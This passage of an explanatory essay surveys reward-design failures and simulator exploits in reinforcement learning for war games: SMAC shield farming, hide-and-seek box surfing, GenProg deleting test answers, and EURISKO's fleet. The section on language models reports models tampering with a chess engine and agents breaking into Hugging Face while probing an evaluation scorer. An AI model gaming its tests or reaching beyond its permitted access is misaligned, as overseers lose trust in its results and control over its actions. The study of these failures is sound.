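The experiment also suggests that more capable agents don't always behave worse. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in the apple game, but more cooperative in a second game, where two wolves hunted a prey and could get a larger reward by catching it together. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that larger networks could learn the more difficult behaviour that brought reward in each game. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone.

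Agents that gave more weight to later rewards attacked more readily. An attack takes time that an agent could spend collecting apples, and the benefit comes only after the rival is gone, so these agents were better able to learn that attacking was worthwhile. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even these agents did not learn to attack.

That restraint depends on the apple game being general-sum. Suppose apples are so plentiful that each agent collects one every two steps whether or not the other is present, and a hit removes the rival for 20 steps. An agent that earns points only for its own apples gains nothing from the hit. If the designers subtract the rival's apples from its score, the same hit is worth 10 points, because the rival misses 10 apples.

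### Why OpenAI Five's opponents could not both gain

OpenAI deliberately made this kind of subtraction in OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the world champions at *Dota 2* in April 2019. Each team has five characters, called heroes, and tries to destroy the main building in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) states the goal as maximising the probability of winning against professional human players. But the training reward counted much more than winning. Every hero on the winning team received 5 points, a hero that died lost 1, and there were further points for gold, experience, health and enemy buildings.

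The program then subtracted the average reward of the enemy team from each hero's reward:

$$r_i' = r_i - \bar{r}_{\text{enemy}}$$

With five heroes on each side, the ten adjusted rewards always add up to zero. If one team earns $S_1$ in total and the other $S_2$, their adjusted totals are $S_1 - S_2$ and $S_2 - S_1$.

Subtracting the opposing team's reward from a team's own guards against long exchanges of fire that raise both sides' shaped rewards. OpenAI Five was exposed to that risk because it played 80% of its training games against its current self and the rest against older versions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a kill gives a team 1.5 points through gold and experience, and a death takes away 1 point. If each team killed one hero, both would gain 0.5 points, but the subtraction would reduce each team's reward to zero.

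Learning agents can collude in practice. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment with PAIRED, a training method in which one agent, the adversary, is meant to set useful challenges for two others, the antagonist and the protagonist. The adversary and the antagonist both gain when the antagonist outscores the protagonist. In a robotics version, the adversary controlled forces on the robot's joints. It appeared to recognise which agent it faced, and it made the task easier for the antagonist and much harder for the protagonist. The researchers never fully established how it told them apart.

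A zero-sum reward can't distinguish an outcome that is equally good for both sides from one that is equally bad for both, which doesn't matter in *Dota 2* but would in a simulated crisis. In the earlier example, each side scores +0.5 for a ceasefire and −1 for mutual destruction. Subtracting the opponent's reward stops the two sides from profiting together, but it makes a ceasefire worth $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ to each side and mutual destruction worth $-1 - (-1) = 0$. Training would therefore no longer favour the ceasefire over mutual destruction.

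OpenAI Five's reward did penalize the agent's own losses, but the penalty shrank during the game. Heroes grow much more powerful as a game goes on, so late events would otherwise bring far larger rewards than early ones. To keep late rewards from outweighing early ones, the program multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the time in minutes. After 40 minutes, a hero's death subtracted about 0.13 points instead of 1, while victory still gave 5 points to every hero on the team. As a game went on, the reward therefore came closer to counting only the result.

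In a small test run, Berner and colleagues also removed all the intermediate points and trained a network from the start on wins and losses alone. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. On their scale of playing strength, where random play scores 0, it reached 155, compared with about 100 for the hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. It played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights near the end.

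Even this reward depended on more than who won, because the program discounted later rewards slightly at every step. At the rate used, a win after 20 minutes was worth about 70% of an immediate one, and a win after 40 minutes about 49%. This favoured quick wins and slow defeats, although neither preference is part of the rules of *Dota 2*. The test run also needed many more games to reach the same strength as a run with the intermediate points, and OpenAI Five kept those points throughout its training.

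## Agents that stopped trying to win

OpenAI Five earned points for many things besides victory and still won its games. In other war games, agents stopped trying to win. Some prolonged a fight because they earned more points by fighting than by finishing, while others avoided fighting and settled for a draw. The two failures look alike but have different causes, and a reward that prevents the first can cause the second.

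### Shields that grow back

At each step of a SMAC battle, the default shaped reward for the whole team is

$$r_t = \kappa\,(d_t + 10\,k_t + 200\,w_t)$$

where $d_t$ is the damage dealt, $k_t$ is the number of enemies killed, $w_t$ is 1 on victory and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa$ scales the maximum to about 20.

Agents can keep damaging an enemy that recovers. Every unit in the Protoss army, one of three in *StarCraft II*, has a shield that an attacker must remove before the unit loses any health. The shield can regrow if the unit takes no new damage. SMAC rewarded agents for damaging shields as well as health, and it deducted nothing when a shield recovered. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work on SMAC, told Dharna and colleagues that his team's agents had chances to kill Protoss units but repeatedly let the shields recover and attacked again.

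Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy's shield regrows 20 points every 10 steps and that 150 steps remain. The agents can remove those 20 points 15 times, which earns a reward of 300, more than the bonus of 200 for winning.

Discounting makes the comparison between farming and winning closer. Samvelyan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward loses 1% of its value for each step of delay. At the start, the 300 points from farming one shield are worth about 147, so a team that could win immediately should do so. But farming two shields that regrow at the same time is worth about 295, and the bonus for a victory 100 steps away is worth only about 73.

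A separate group of researchers saw the same failure. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a battle in which the agents control three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which are much stronger at close range. After a short period of training, the agents won almost every game. Later, their average reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable.

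This was the only one of SMAC's 14 battles that the method did not master, although several others also have Protoss enemies. The likely reason is that the Stalkers have to win by kiting, which means retreating between shots. Enemy shields can regrow during the retreat, so the agents could let them recover just by retreating a little longer than necessary. In close combat, an enemy left alive to recover keeps hitting back.

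The paper infers the farming from the training curve, while Samvelyan describes the behaviour itself, so the two accounts support each other. Designers can also check the reward total. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a simplified version of SMAC, notes that regrowth can push a team's total above the nominal maximum of 20, so a total far above 20 should make a designer suspect farming.

SMAC's designers later patched the exploit, but according to Dharna and colleagues, the agents then broke the simulator itself. Another remake, in *JaxMARL* (2023), gives Protoss units no shields, and its Zerg units, which belong to the third army, don't recover health. Zerg units do recover in the original, but only by 0.38 points per second, so agents would earn little by farming them.

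Dharna and colleagues compare the shields to the targets in *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Both games rewarded agents for something that regenerates. In *CoastRunners*, an agent trained on the game's score circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored about 20% more than human players.

### Points that cannot be farmed

Potential-based shaping would have closed this loophole, because it takes points back when progress is lost. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. With discounting, the extra reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is

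$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is the potential and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the short proof that these rewards cannot favour one policy over another. Over a game of $T$ steps, they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero when the game ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same for every policy.

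In potential-based reward shaping, the potential must be set to zero when an episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each potential normally cancels at the next step, but the last one has no next step to cancel it. If designers forget to set the potential to zero at a time limit, part of it stays in the total reward, and training can favor policies that increase that remainder. After 150 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, the remainder is still 22% of the final potential.

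For the Protoss, the potential could be minus the enemy's total health and shield points. Ignoring the discount, agents would then lose as much reward when a shield recovered as they had gained by damaging it. SMAC's damage reward subtracts nothing when shields recover, and no potential can produce such a reward, because a potential that returns to its old value has risen exactly as much as it has fallen.

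With discounting, a cycle can still yield a small net reward. If an enemy has 100 points in total, a hit for 20 earns 20.8 and the recovery takes away 19. For this reason, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against saying that cycles earn nothing. But agents that collect the extra 1.8 also postpone the rest of their shaping reward, which loses value in the meantime. The discounted total for the game is 100 whether or not they repeatedly hit the shield and let it recover.

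Conversely, a designer who knows nothing about a game's rules or rewards can be sure of preserving the best policy only with shaping of this form. Someone who knows more can sometimes use other bonuses safely. For example, SMAC gives 10 points per kill, but an agent can't collect them endlessly because each enemy dies only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes more generally between one-time bonuses, which cannot accumulate but may still change which course of play scores best, and bonuses that the agent can earn at every step, which may favour longer games.

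*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting any existing bonus reward into a potential-based one. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion could change the best policy. They proposed shrinking the bonus rewards to zero by the end of training.

The theorem is also limited to the best policy, which training may never find. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* illustrates this with an agent that walks towards a goal and can die in lava. The shaping potential measures the distance to the goal, scaled to run from −1 at the farthest point to zero at the goal. When the agent is halfway there, the best step forward earns a shaping reward of about 0.12, but a step into lava ends the game, resets the potential to zero and earns 0.5. Only the task's own reward makes death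 worse than success, and an agent that hasn't yet reached the goal has little experience of that reward.

The same would happen in a battle. If Blue loses its last soldier while Red still has 120 health points, the potential jumps from −120 to zero, and Blue receives 120 points for the step in which it was wiped out. This is harmless over the whole game, since a winning Blue side would have collected those points earlier, but it could easily mislead a policy early in training.

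### Mining, or flying away

In one of the first attempts to train neural networks on the full game of *StarCraft II*, agents either farmed points or avoided defeat, depending on the reward. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) introduced a programming interface for the game and tested it with a few standard agents. A player gathers minerals and gas, constructs buildings and raises an army, and wins by destroying every enemy building. The agents played against the easiest of the game's ten built-in opponents, in games limited to 30 minutes.

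Some of the agents were rewarded according to the game's own score, which adds up a player's unspent resources, research, units and buildings. Spending minerals on a soldier leaves the score unchanged, and losing the soldier lowers it, so the direct way to raise it is to keep mining. Most of these agents left their original workers mining and built nothing else. This was a poor strategy even for the score, since additional workers would have mined more.

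The other agents received only 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Vinyals and colleagues trained three kinds of network, with 100 runs of 600 million steps for each method, and no agent learned to win a single game. The most successful agent played as the Terrans, whose buildings can fly, and moved its buildings out of the opponent's range. The opponent then had trouble destroying them all within 30 minutes, after which the game counted as a tie.

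The reward included no extra points for damage or minerals, so they can't explain this behaviour. The agent improved its result from −1 to 0 under the reward that Vinyals and colleagues said they really cared about. It may be sensible for a weak army to avoid a battle it would lose, and many human commanders have done the same. The agent's behaviour looks like a failure mainly because the opponent was the easiest available and the researchers had hoped for an agent that could beat it.

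### What a draw is worth

Running away for a draw worth 0 pays when the chance $p$ of winning a fight is below one half. Designers can move that threshold by giving a draw another value, $\delta$. Since fighting is worth $2p - 1$, it is better than a draw only if

$$p > \frac{1 + \delta}{2}$$

| Value of a draw | Running away is better when the chance of winning is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 25% |
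| −1 | never |

For agents that had never won a game, $p$ was close to zero. Fighting was therefore worth about −1 and flying away was worth 0, so the reward favoured flight. Here $p$ is the agent's current chance of winning, not the chance it could reach with practice. An agent that flees gets no practice in fighting, so its chance stays low and flight remains the better choice. A competent player should win well over half its games against such an easy opponent, so the best policy under this reward would have been to fight.

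Scoring a draw as −1, as SMAC's plain reward does for timeouts, removes the incentive to flee, since the expected score from fighting, $2p - 1$, is never below −1. But an agent that never wins scores −1 whether it flees or fights, so it learns nothing from either. If a draw scores 0, the agent at least learns to survive, which might be a useful first step.

The score for a draw also affects which risks a trained agent takes. If a win scores 1 and a draw scores −1, the same as a defeat, an agent with a 2% chance of winning should attack, because its expected score is −0.96. That may be right for a tournament in which only wins count, but a military planner would get an army that attacks against hopeless odds when it could have withdrawn. A designer who wants more aggressive play can score a draw between 0 and −1. At −0.5, for instance, an agent should attack if it has at least one chance in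 four of winning.

### Bombs that kill their owner

Some agents avoid fighting because they can't survive their own weapons long enough to learn to use them. Pommerman is a research version of the console game *Bomberman*, proposed as a test for learning agents in *Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018). Four players start in the corners of an 11 by 11 board, with wooden walls between them. Each can move, wait or lay a bomb, which explodes ten steps later and kills any player in reach of the blast, including the one who laid it. The last player or team alive wins, and the game is a tie if time runs out first.

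Bombs are the only weapon and the only way through the wooden walls, but an untrained agent that lays one often dies. Resnick and colleagues report that agents can therefore learn never to lay them. This is a *local optimum*, a policy that any small change makes worse, even though a very different policy would do much better.

In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) worked out how dangerous the bombs are by counting every path an agent could take between laying a bomb and the explosion. On a typical starting board, an agent that moves at random has about a 40% chance of being in the blast. Even in the middle of an empty board, the chance is 16%. In one narrow corridor, only one of the nearly two million ($5^9$) possible sequences of moves is safe.

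An agent may need to lay eight bombs just to reach its opponents. With a 40% risk of dying each time, it survives all eight with probability $0.6^8$, or about 1.7%. Suppose, generously, that it then always wins, and that an agent without bombs always draws. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, laying bombs earns an average of $0.017 - 0.983$, or about −0.97. If a draw scores 0, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the agent does far better without bombs. If a draw scores −1, laying bombs is better by 0.03, but the agent must learn this from only one win in about 60 games.

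An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a win. Gao and colleagues point out that many wins in Pommerman happen because the opponents blow themselves up. Training then reinforces whatever the agent was doing at the time, even if it was doing nothing.

To test whether the danger of random moves was the obstacle, Gao and colleagues made the game much easier by having the opponents stand still. An agent only had to blast its way to them and kill them within 800 steps. It also received small extra rewards, such as 0.5 for killing an opponent and 0.01 for destroying a piece of wooden wall. After five days of training and 400,000 games, it had not succeeded once.

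The researchers then added a filter that blocked any move it calculated would lead to certain death. With the filter, agents learned to beat the motionless opponents. They then won about 40% of their games against three copies of a hand-written program, where a player of equal strength would win about 25%. In team games against the same program, they won about 70%. *Skynet* (2019) describes a similar filter in an agent that placed second among the learning agents at a 2018 Pommerman competition.

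This experiment is good evidence that the main problem was *exploration*, the process of trying actions to learn what they lead to. A draw was worth 0 throughout, and the agents succeeded once the filter kept them alive. However, the experiment did not measure how often the unfiltered agents laid bombs. The claim that agents stop using bombs comes from Resnick and colleagues, who mention it without giving figures.

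Lowering the value of a draw is not enough by itself. *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that an agent that scored −1 for both ties and losses, with no shaping rewards, struggled to learn and got worse against one of its opponents. *Backplay* (2018) also gave −1 for everything except a win, but it helped its agents with recorded games by an expert program. One agent learned to "throw" bombs by laying them and kicking them at opponents, which Resnick and colleagues say not even novice humans try.

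Shield farming arose because SMAC rewarded damage as well as victory. Rewarding only victory would stop it, if the agents could still learn. The flying buildings appeared when the reward already depended only on the result, because a draw was worth more than a fight the agent expected to lose. In Pommerman, even a well-chosen reward would not have been enough, because most agents died before they could learn what their bombs were useful for.

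## Cheating: winning through faults in the simulator

The Terran agents that flew their buildings out of reach used a move that *StarCraft II* allows, and they earned only a draw. Other agents have won outright by exploiting a fault in the game's program.

When people say that an agent trained by reinforcement learning cheated, they can only be describing how it won, not what it meant to do. A person who cheats at cards knowingly breaks a rule, but reinforcement learning doesn't give the agent rules to follow. The agent tries actions, and the program either carries them out or doesn't. If the code lets a soldier stand inside a wall, then standing there is a move like any other.

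A win counts as cheating here if it depends on a *simulator exploit*, a gain that comes from a fault or gap in the game's program rather than from the contest the program represents. To identify an exploit, it helps to ask whether correcting the program would remove the advantage, and whether the designers would want to correct it once they knew. Shield farming in SMAC is not an exploit by the first test, because the shields worked as the game's makers intended and the fault was in the reward.

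The fault can be in the simulated physics, in the software that connects the agent to the game, or in the program that plays the other side.

### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

The best-documented exploits of simulated physics come from a game of hide-and-seek. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), a team mostly from OpenAI, describe it in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Nobody shoots, but two teams compete, fortifying and storming positions much as players do in a war game.

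One to three hiders face one to three seekers among randomly placed rooms and walls. The arena also contains three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. An agent can push itself in any direction along the floor, turn, grab an object in front of it, and lock that object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and neither team receives a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders receive 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite, and neither team is rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.

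The agents trained by self-play, and new strategies appeared at long intervals.

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers move ramps to the shelters and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
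| About 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to the shelters |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

After the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp and step onto the box. If a seeker holds on to the box beneath it and pushes itself forward, the box moves too, so the seeker can ride it to the shelter and jump in. Baker and colleagues call this *box surfing*. They had expected the contest to end once the ramps were locked, because the seekers seemed to have no tool left.

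An agent can move a crate while standing on it because the program applies the agent's pushing force whether or not the agent touches the ground. A person can't do this, because there is nothing outside the crate to push against.

Nobody patched box surfing, and the hiders learned to counter it by locking the boxes during the preparation time. Teams of one or two often ran out of time, and the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned this defence. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

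The fault was in the program from the first game, but the seekers learned to use it only after about 380 million games. They could carry a ramp to the shelter until the hiders began locking ramps away, so before then they had little reason to ride a box. Long training without an exploit is therefore weak evidence that a simulator has no faults, especially in self-play, where each new defence can make a previously useless trick worth learning.

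### Running away for ever

An earlier exploit was much simpler. According to Dharna and colleagues, the first versions of the arena had no outer boundary, so the hiders used their head start to grab a loose wall and run backwards with it, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The hiders always won this way, because the wall blocked the view of seekers who could otherwise have spotted them from far away on the open plain.

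The researchers enclosed the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it. In the published version, an agent that goes outside an 18-metre square receives −10, which cancels the reward for ten steps of successful hiding.

Packt Hub, a technology news site, describes the exploits differently from Dharna and colleagues. In its version, the hiders carried a box instead of a wall, and only in rare cases, when nothing penalised them for leaving. The two accounts may describe different stages of the project. A milder form of the behaviour also appeared when Baker and colleagues trained one hider against one seeker in arenas without walls, where the hider learned to run away behind a box. Ramps and box surfing never came into use, an example of how a simple trick that works well enough can keep agents from learning anything more interesting.

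Hiders also learned to get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner of the arena at the right angle, so that it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. Baker and colleagues used a simpler arena in which either team lost reward for taking an object outside. That rule would penalize this trick, though they don't present the rule as a response to it. Packt Hub reports that seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

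OpenAI says in its post about the experiment that it did not know the environment supported some of these strategies, and that agents often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics.

### How a solid object passes through a wall

Faults of this kind are hard to avoid because of how simulators represent motion. The program advances time in small steps and checks after each one whether any objects overlap. At 50 steps per second, an object moving at 10 metres per second travels 20 centimetres between checks. If a wall is 10 centimetres thick, the object can be in front of it at one check and behind it at the next, so the program never registers a collision.

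When the simulator finds that two objects overlap, it pushes them apart, and an agent can also exploit that push. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that evolved the bodies of soft simulated robots. To save computation, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between checks, and the push that corrected this made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers had to raise the minimum size, damp contact with the ground and change how the simulator chose its time steps.

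In another of their stories, players of the video game *NERO* train robots by placing obstacles around them. The robots were supposed to learn to walk around walls, but they evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in the commercial software the game ran on.

Learning programs can also exploit errors in a simulator's arithmetic. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. The score penalised large forces on the aircraft and the pilot. Near-perfect controllers appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious. They were braking so violently that the force exceeded the largest number the program could store. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

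Feldt's result came much too early for such a difficult problem, which gave him a warning that the hide-and-seek team lacked. But a navy that looked only at the scores would have chosen the most destructive controller in the set.

### Fireballs that fade away

Some simulators have no hand-written physics. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained neural networks to predict what the shooting game *Doom* would show next. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small agent entirely inside those predictions, which takes much less computation than running the real game.

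The agent scored well, but in some early runs it had learned to move so that the monsters never fired. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it disappear, which no player can do in *Doom*. The predictions were reliable only in situations like those in the recorded games, and the agent steered into unfamiliar ones, where the predicted monsters did not behave like real ones. It also had the unusual advantage of being able to read the predicting network's internal state, not just the picture on the screen. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

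This kind of cheating is easier to expose than most because researchers can run the agent in the real game and see whether it still survives. They can rarely do the same for combat simulators, because the real counterpart is a war.

### What happened when others rebuilt the game

Two later projects returned to hide-and-seek. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, rebuilt the game with agents that can fly. Seekers again learned to chase, and hiders again learned to barricade themselves. But these hiders earned a reward for each door or window they blocked, whereas the original hiders received nothing for building, so this is weaker support for the original result than it seems. The new version also has no ramps, which flying agents don't need, so it couldn't test ramp use or box surfing.

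Kamal and colleagues report that their hiders built shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in the original, but the original figure counts whole games. At 240 steps each, 25 million games are 6 billion steps. Even with the units corrected, the two projects' rewards and training are too different for a comparison of speed to mean much.

Their agents found faults that Baker and colleagues had not reported. Seekers passed through walls when something hit them at high speed, as can be expected in a simulator that checks for collisions only at intervals. Hiders wedged themselves into the corners of the arena to avoid a large penalty for colliding with a seeker.

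In *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the developer MirroS, one hider played against one seeker, both built on a pretrained AI model. The agents saw the arena only as generated video images, acted by writing short programs, and kept written notes from one round of five games to the next. Hiders built shelters by round 4 (about 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (about 50 games). The report warns that these counts are not a fair measure of learning speed, because a pretrained model already has general knowledge about tools such as ramps. Its comparison with the 2019 study covers shelters and ramps, but not box surfing.

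Shelters appeared in both rebuilt versions, while Kamal and colleagues found new faults. This would make sense if good strategies come mostly from the rules of a game and exploits from the details of one program. The evidence is weak, because there were only two projects and they changed so much else. If this explanation is right, though, training the same agents in a second, independently written simulator would be a useful check, because a tactic that works in only one simulator probably depends on a fault.

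### The army that went back to its old commander

In early work on SMAC, the fault was in the link between the agents and the game. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without a shaping reward, the agents' rewards rose during training, and the researchers believed that the agents were learning to beat other teams in small battles. When the researchers watched some of the battles, they saw the soldiers running out of the "field of control", the area within which the learning agents could command them. The software then gave the soldiers back to the AI that comes with *StarCraft II*, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", and that AI did the fighting.

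Without shaping, the reward could rise only if the agents' side won more often. The win count was correct, and anyone watching only the training curves would have thought the run was healthy.

If the armies are equal and the built-in AI wins half of the battles it takes over, a network whose soldiers run away averages 0, while an untrained network that loses every battle scores −1. To average 0 by fighting, the agents would have to coordinate the movement and fire of every soldier, whereas running away only requires each soldier to keep walking in one direction. Running away also gives the agents early wins, which they usually lack when they are rewarded only for victory.

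Samvelyan's team changed the logic at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues say they would have listed the case among flawed rewards if the team had instead penalised the agents for leaving.

Foerster was directly involved, so his account is good evidence that this happened, but he gives no win rates. The order of events is a little unclear. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke the simulator after the team had patched the shield exploit, while Foerster says the retreat happened in the first experiments without shaping. Both can be true if the team fixed the shaped reward before it tried the unshaped one.

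A handover of control also caused the super-weapons in *Elite Dangerous* by accidentally scrambling the weapons. In SMAC, however, training made the handover more frequent because it led to more wins.

Designers can guard against this by watching a sample of games, which was enough here. They could also record which program issued each order. A simpler clue is a win rate that levels off at exactly the built-in AI's own rate, because an army that always hands control to that AI can't win more often than it does.

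### Moves that crash the opponent

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate class in AI at the University of Texas at Austin that ended with a tournament between students' programs. They played five-in-a-row, a larger relative of noughts and crosses, on an infinite board. Lehman and colleagues report that most entries used conventional methods to search through possible moves. Another entry, a neural network produced by digital evolution, won many games by immediately placing a piece extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

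The network could make such moves because its output units used an exponential function, which meant a modest change inside the network could shift the chosen square enormously. For example, an input of 10 gives an output of about 22,000. Storing every square of a board 22,000 squares wide and high, at one byte each, takes 484 megabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997.

This could happen without the network representing anything about memory or crashes. Distant opening moves were followed by wins, so evolution kept the networks that made them. In ordinary five-in-a-row, the move is terrible because it wastes a turn. An opponent that stored only the occupied squares would have been unaffected and gained a free move.

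Miikkulainen co-wrote the collection, so the story comes from someone who was there. But he and his colleagues published it about twenty years later, and they don't say how many games were won this way.

### Players that have read the rules

Language models differ because the enormous amounts of text they learn from include the rules of chess and many discussions of cheating. Bondarenko and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act, sometimes tampered with the game when told to beat a strong chess engine. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

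The usual meaning of cheating fits the chess case better than the seeker on a box, because the chess model had learned from text that explains which ways of winning at chess are allowed. The wording of the instruction still matters, since a model told only to win could fail to infer that it should win by playing chess.

Tampering by itself doesn't show that a program represents the rules it breaks. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. In one set of experiments, GenProg scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With no answers left to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its rivals. A person who did this would be cheating deliberately, but GenProg had only made random changes and kept those that scored well.

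### Is riding a box cheating?

Box surfing depends on a fault in the simulator that lets agents push themselves while they aren't touching the ground. It is less clear whether the designers would want to correct that fault, because Baker and colleagues treat box surfing in two ways. They present it as one of the six strategies that show how competition leads agents to use tools. Near the end of the same paper, they list it with the hiders' endless running among the "small inaccuracies" that agents exploited, and they call for ways to build environments without such behaviour.

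These statements are compatible given the experiment's purpose. Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether competition alone would keep producing new strategies. Box surfing was a new strategy, and it led to a countermeasure. Endless running stopped the contest, so they removed it. Someone training real robots to search buildings would have no use for box surfing, and any training spent on it or on the defence against it would be wasted.

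Dharna and colleagues class riding the boxes as an exploit, because the designers wanted strategies like those a human might try, which didn't rely on flaws in the physics. That standard is not entirely clear. Human players respect real-world physics because they have no alternative, but one who played this game with a controller and discovered that boxes can be ridden would very likely ride them.

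So the decision is up to whoever will use the result, and two users can reasonably disagree about the same victory. In the five-in-a-row tournament, a crashed program forfeited, so the evolved network's wins were valid under the rules. A teacher who wanted to find the best player would discard those wins, while one who wanted to test how robust the students' programs were might count them. A military planner might regard overloading the enemy's computers as a legitimate tactic, but it would work only if the enemy's real computers had the same weakness as the simulated opponent.

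There is much less room for disagreement about the SMAC retreat. The agents won, but they had learned only to give up command of their army, and the researchers wanted agents that could command one.

A behaviour can also look like cheating without exploiting a fault in the simulator. Baker and colleagues tried a version of their game in which two seekers collected food and three hiders had to protect it. The hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. During the first half of each game, when only the hiders could move, they pushed the seekers into a corner and walled them in with long boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

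The researchers tried several penalties for hiders that went near the walls. When the penalty applied throughout the game, training took longer, and the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers into the corner with a long box. More accurate physics would not have prevented any of this, since real people can also push one another and block the way with boxes. To stop it, the designers would have had to add a rule, such as one that children playing hide-and-seek would probably insist on, that nobody may touch a seeker before the search begins.

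## Extreme tactics that the rules allow

The hiders broke no rule and lost nothing when they walled in the seekers. Other agents have won with legal moves that brought heavy losses or serious risk. An agent may sacrifice half its fleet, or fly straight at an enemy aircraft to get a shot. These moves shock experienced players, who would have protected what the agent sacrificed or risked.

An *extreme tactic* is a move that the rules allow but that experienced humans would reject because of the losses or risks involved. Examples include abandoning the homeland in Diplomacy and a language model using nuclear weapons in a simulated crisis. Unlike a simulator exploit, an extreme tactic may still work in a perfect simulation, so designers who dislike it have to forbid the move or change the objective to penalize those losses and risks.

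Some extreme tactics are bad play. Others are sound, and shock people only because nobody had tried them. Still others work only because the simulation doesn't penalize losses. Researchers can tell these apart by testing a tactic against strong opponents, then adding a penalty for losses and checking whether the tactic is still worth using.

### Ninety-six ships against twenty

In July 1981, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University won a national tournament of the space-war game *Traveller* with a fleet he had designed using his program EURISKO. He had never played the game before the tournament. EURISKO combined written concepts, such as armour and agility, guided by *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, and could also write new heuristics. It was not a neural network.

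Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet. Lenat writes in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program, that each ship had about 50 features to set and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. That makes far too many combinations to try them all. The game's designers had used a mathematical model to look for the best fleet, and their results pointed to about twenty huge ships.

Lenat started the program with a fleet much like that. EURISKO altered the design, simulated a battle between two versions, and compared the winner with the loser. It turned the differences into rules, such as "more armour is better", and used them to choose its next alterations. Energy guns, for example, started with a value of 500 out of 1,000, which fell to 100 after simulations showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make them useless against it. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its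 Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports some 10,000 simulated battles. Except where Lenat intervened, a design survived if it won, as it would under an objective that counts only victory.

The final fleet had 96 ships, of which 75 were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. According to *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's blog post, their hulls were hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap under the rules. Most opponents brought about twenty agile ships with little armour and one enormous gun each. Lenat gives these figures for a typical battle:

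| Exchanges of fire | Lenat's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

One more exchange of fire destroyed the last enemy ship. In each exchange, Lenat's side lost more ships than it sank, but a smaller share of its fleet than the enemy did.

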